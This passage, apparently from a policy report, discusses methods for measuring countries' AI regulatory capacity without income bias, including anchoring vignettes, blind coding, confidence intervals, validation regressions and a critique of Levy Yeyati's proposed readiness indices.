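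The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position among the same expert's ratings of the vignettes. Suppose two experts each rate their own country's AI regulator and three invented ones, which range from weak to strong, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Weak regulator | Middling regulator | Strong regulator | Own country | Position, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient expert | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 (level with the middling one) |
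| Strict expert | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 (between middling and strong) |

The lenient expert gives the higher raw rating, but the strict expert's country comes out ahead.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that respondents use the scale in the same way for the invented cases as for the real one. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand each description in the same way. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, later developed ways to evaluate and choose vignettes.

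V-Dem, a democracy project, uses vignettes that name no country or year to help correct for strict and lenient experts, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V-Dem Measurement Model*. This correction assumes response consistency, meaning that experts judge the vignettes by the same standard as real cases. That assumption would fail if experts rated real regulators more generously because their countries are rich, which they might do but can't do for an unnamed regulator. The vignettes would then correct for strictness but not for the bias toward rich countries.

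An experiment could measure how much a country's wealth alone raises expert ratings. All the experts would rate the same description of an invented regulator, except that half of them, chosen at random, would read that it belongs to a wealthy country and the other half that it belongs to a poor one. If the first group rates it 0.3 higher on average, the label accounts for that difference. This halo effect may be larger for real countries that experts have visited and read about.

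### Documents without country names

Coders who score laws and strategies may also give higher scores to countries they admire. Hiding the country's identity from them would remove most of that effect. National researchers would collect and translate the documents, a central team would remove the names of places, currencies and agencies, and two coders elsewhere would score the text. Adeleke and colleagues already have researchers in each country and several layers of review for GIRAI, so they would mainly need to change what the reviewers see.

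Even with country names hidden, coders could easily recognise some documents, such as any that quote the EU's AI Act. Compilers can measure how much the names matter by having one group of coders score 200 documents with names visible and another group score the same documents with names hidden. If visible names add 4 points to the scores of rich countries' documents and nothing to those of poor countries, the 4 points are a halo effect from coders' impressions of rich countries.

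### Missing data and intervals

Replacing a missing value with the average for the country's income group breaks invariance, because two equally capable countries in different income groups then get different values. Using an earlier figure from the same country avoids this, and so does predicting the value from the country's other capacity items, provided those items have passed the bias test.

When neither is available, the index should show what is unknown. The hypothetical country with data on seven of ten indicators scored 42.5 or 57.5, depending on which income group was used to fill the gaps. Its own data establish only that the total is between 35 and 65.

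Intervals should replace ranks in the published results too. V-Dem's methodology document calls it "fundamentally misguided" to treat measures of complex concepts as equally good for every place and time. V-Dem advises users that measurement error doesn't explain the difference between two scores when their confidence intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, because if each score has a standard error of 5 points, the 95 per cent intervals separate only when the scores are 19.6 points apart, while a direct test of the difference needs only 13.9. An index could avoid this problem by publishing the probability that one country is ahead of another.

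Repeated data can make uncertainty intervals too narrow. V-Dem's experts often give a country the same rating for decades, and counting each year as new evidence of agreement would make the experts look extremely reliable. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat a period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. An AI index should do the same with a law that nobody has amended for three years.

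### Checking scores against later events

Compilers should publish their scores and predictions before the events they will use to check them. They could check them against the next widely reported failure of a frontier model, the next round of the hidden-flaw exercise, and whether developers fix the problems that regulators report to them.

The index should have to beat two cheap rivals, GDP per capita and a general rating of government effectiveness. In one of the pandemic studies, the general rating predicted deaths better than the specialised index did. The comparison needs a regression with income in it:

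outcome = a + b × score + c × income

A clearly positive b would mean that the score adds information beyond GDP. Random error alone can produce a positive c, so a positive c does not prove that the index is biased against rich states. Suppose rich states have an average capacity of 0.5 and poor states −0.5, and error makes up a fifth of the variance in scores within each group. Among states that score exactly 0, expected capacity is 0.1 for the rich ones and −0.1 for the poor ones, because error has probably lowered the rich states' scores and raised the poor states'. The rich states will then do slightly better than their scores predict even though the index is not biased against them, so item bias needs a separate test.

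### A common core and chosen modules

Levy Yeyati objects instead that existing indices judge Norway and Nigeria by the same standard. He proposes two indices. The Composite Readiness-Preparedness Index (CoRPI) would give comparable scores from existing data. The Adaptive AI Readiness Index (AARI) would measure foundations common to all countries, such as digital infrastructure and institutional quality, and the ability to learn and adapt. Each country would add modules on innovation, economic growth, social resilience or development, and would set the weights after consulting businesses and civil society. He wants Latin American countries to pilot the AARI for 12 months, with support from regional bodies such as the Inter-American Development Bank.

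The proposed AARI has advantages for planning. It would have no league table, so Uruguay could close a gap without overtaking Estonia. It would be voluntary and have no link to development finance, so countries would have one less reason to inflate their results. A country with no AI industry could choose to measure AI in farming or rural clinics.

Levy Yeyati's proposal is much weaker as a cure for income bias. He wants to calibrate indicators to a country's stage of development, because the same rate of smartphone ownership means different things in rural Mali and in Singapore. Adjusting scores for income helps with comparing effort, but it gives equally capable states different marks when their incomes differ. Letting countries choose their modules also makes totals impossible to compare. If one country scores 70 on growth and 30 on rights, and another scores 30 and 70, each can pick its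 better module and report 70.

Letting governments choose modules could also let them avoid the most relevant questions. Levy Yeyati's illustrative indicators include how often independent auditors examine high-risk AI systems and what share of government AI projects have reports on transparency or bias testing. These come closer to measuring regulatory capacity than most of what current indices count. But he lists them under inclusive AI, so a government that chose the innovation module might never have to report them.

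The comparable part would not solve the problem either. He says the CoRPI should eliminate income biases, but he would build it only by sorting existing indicators into six pillars, removing duplicates, rescaling and averaging. None of these steps checks whether an indicator tracks income, and the pillars include digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. The CoRPI would also rank countries, so governments would still have a reason to pursue higher scores.

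His structure could still work for frontier oversight if its contents were changed. The core would contain the reference-task items, which would be identical for every state and tested for bias. Modules on health, farming or policing would appear beside the core, with no combined total.

### Secrecy, small numbers, cost and gaming

Governments keep some of their best testing secret. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because many of their rules are unpublished, and researchers can't distinguish an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. An index that scored secret work, such as the classified American cyber tests, as 0 would probably be biased against rich states, since they are more likely to have intelligence agencies that can test models. Marking this work "uncertain" and widening the interval would be fairer. A government could narrow the interval by letting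 an auditor with security clearance confirm that a test took place, without revealing details.

Having too few countries is a harder problem. In the invented example with 136 countries, the 95 per cent interval for γ runs from about 0.5 to 2.1, so even a large bias is hard to measure precisely. With only 20 countries in the same mix, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 3.3, and the test could not distinguish a severe bias from none. Fewer than 20 countries may have enough testing activity to observe. For now, a measure would have to rely mainly on anchors and item design to limit income bias, and the statistical test could catch only gross errors.

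Careful expert rating requires a large pool of experts. V-Dem usually recruits seven or more experts per question to end up with five, because some never finish. It has used an average of 38 experts per country, and it rejects people with close ties to parties or senior officials. Frontier AI has a much smaller pool of experts, and some of them work for the government institutes they would have to rate.

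The experts also need protection. V-Dem keeps their names secret partly because some live under repressive governments, and partly because international bodies use its data, which gives countries a reason to try to influence the ratings.

Even with honest raters, officials could game the measure by learning which items count and preparing for them. Changing the items every year would make preparation harder, but scores from different years are comparable only if some items, called anchors, stay the same. The hidden-flaw exercise partly avoids this conflict because the organisers can keep the task the same and plant a different flaw each year.
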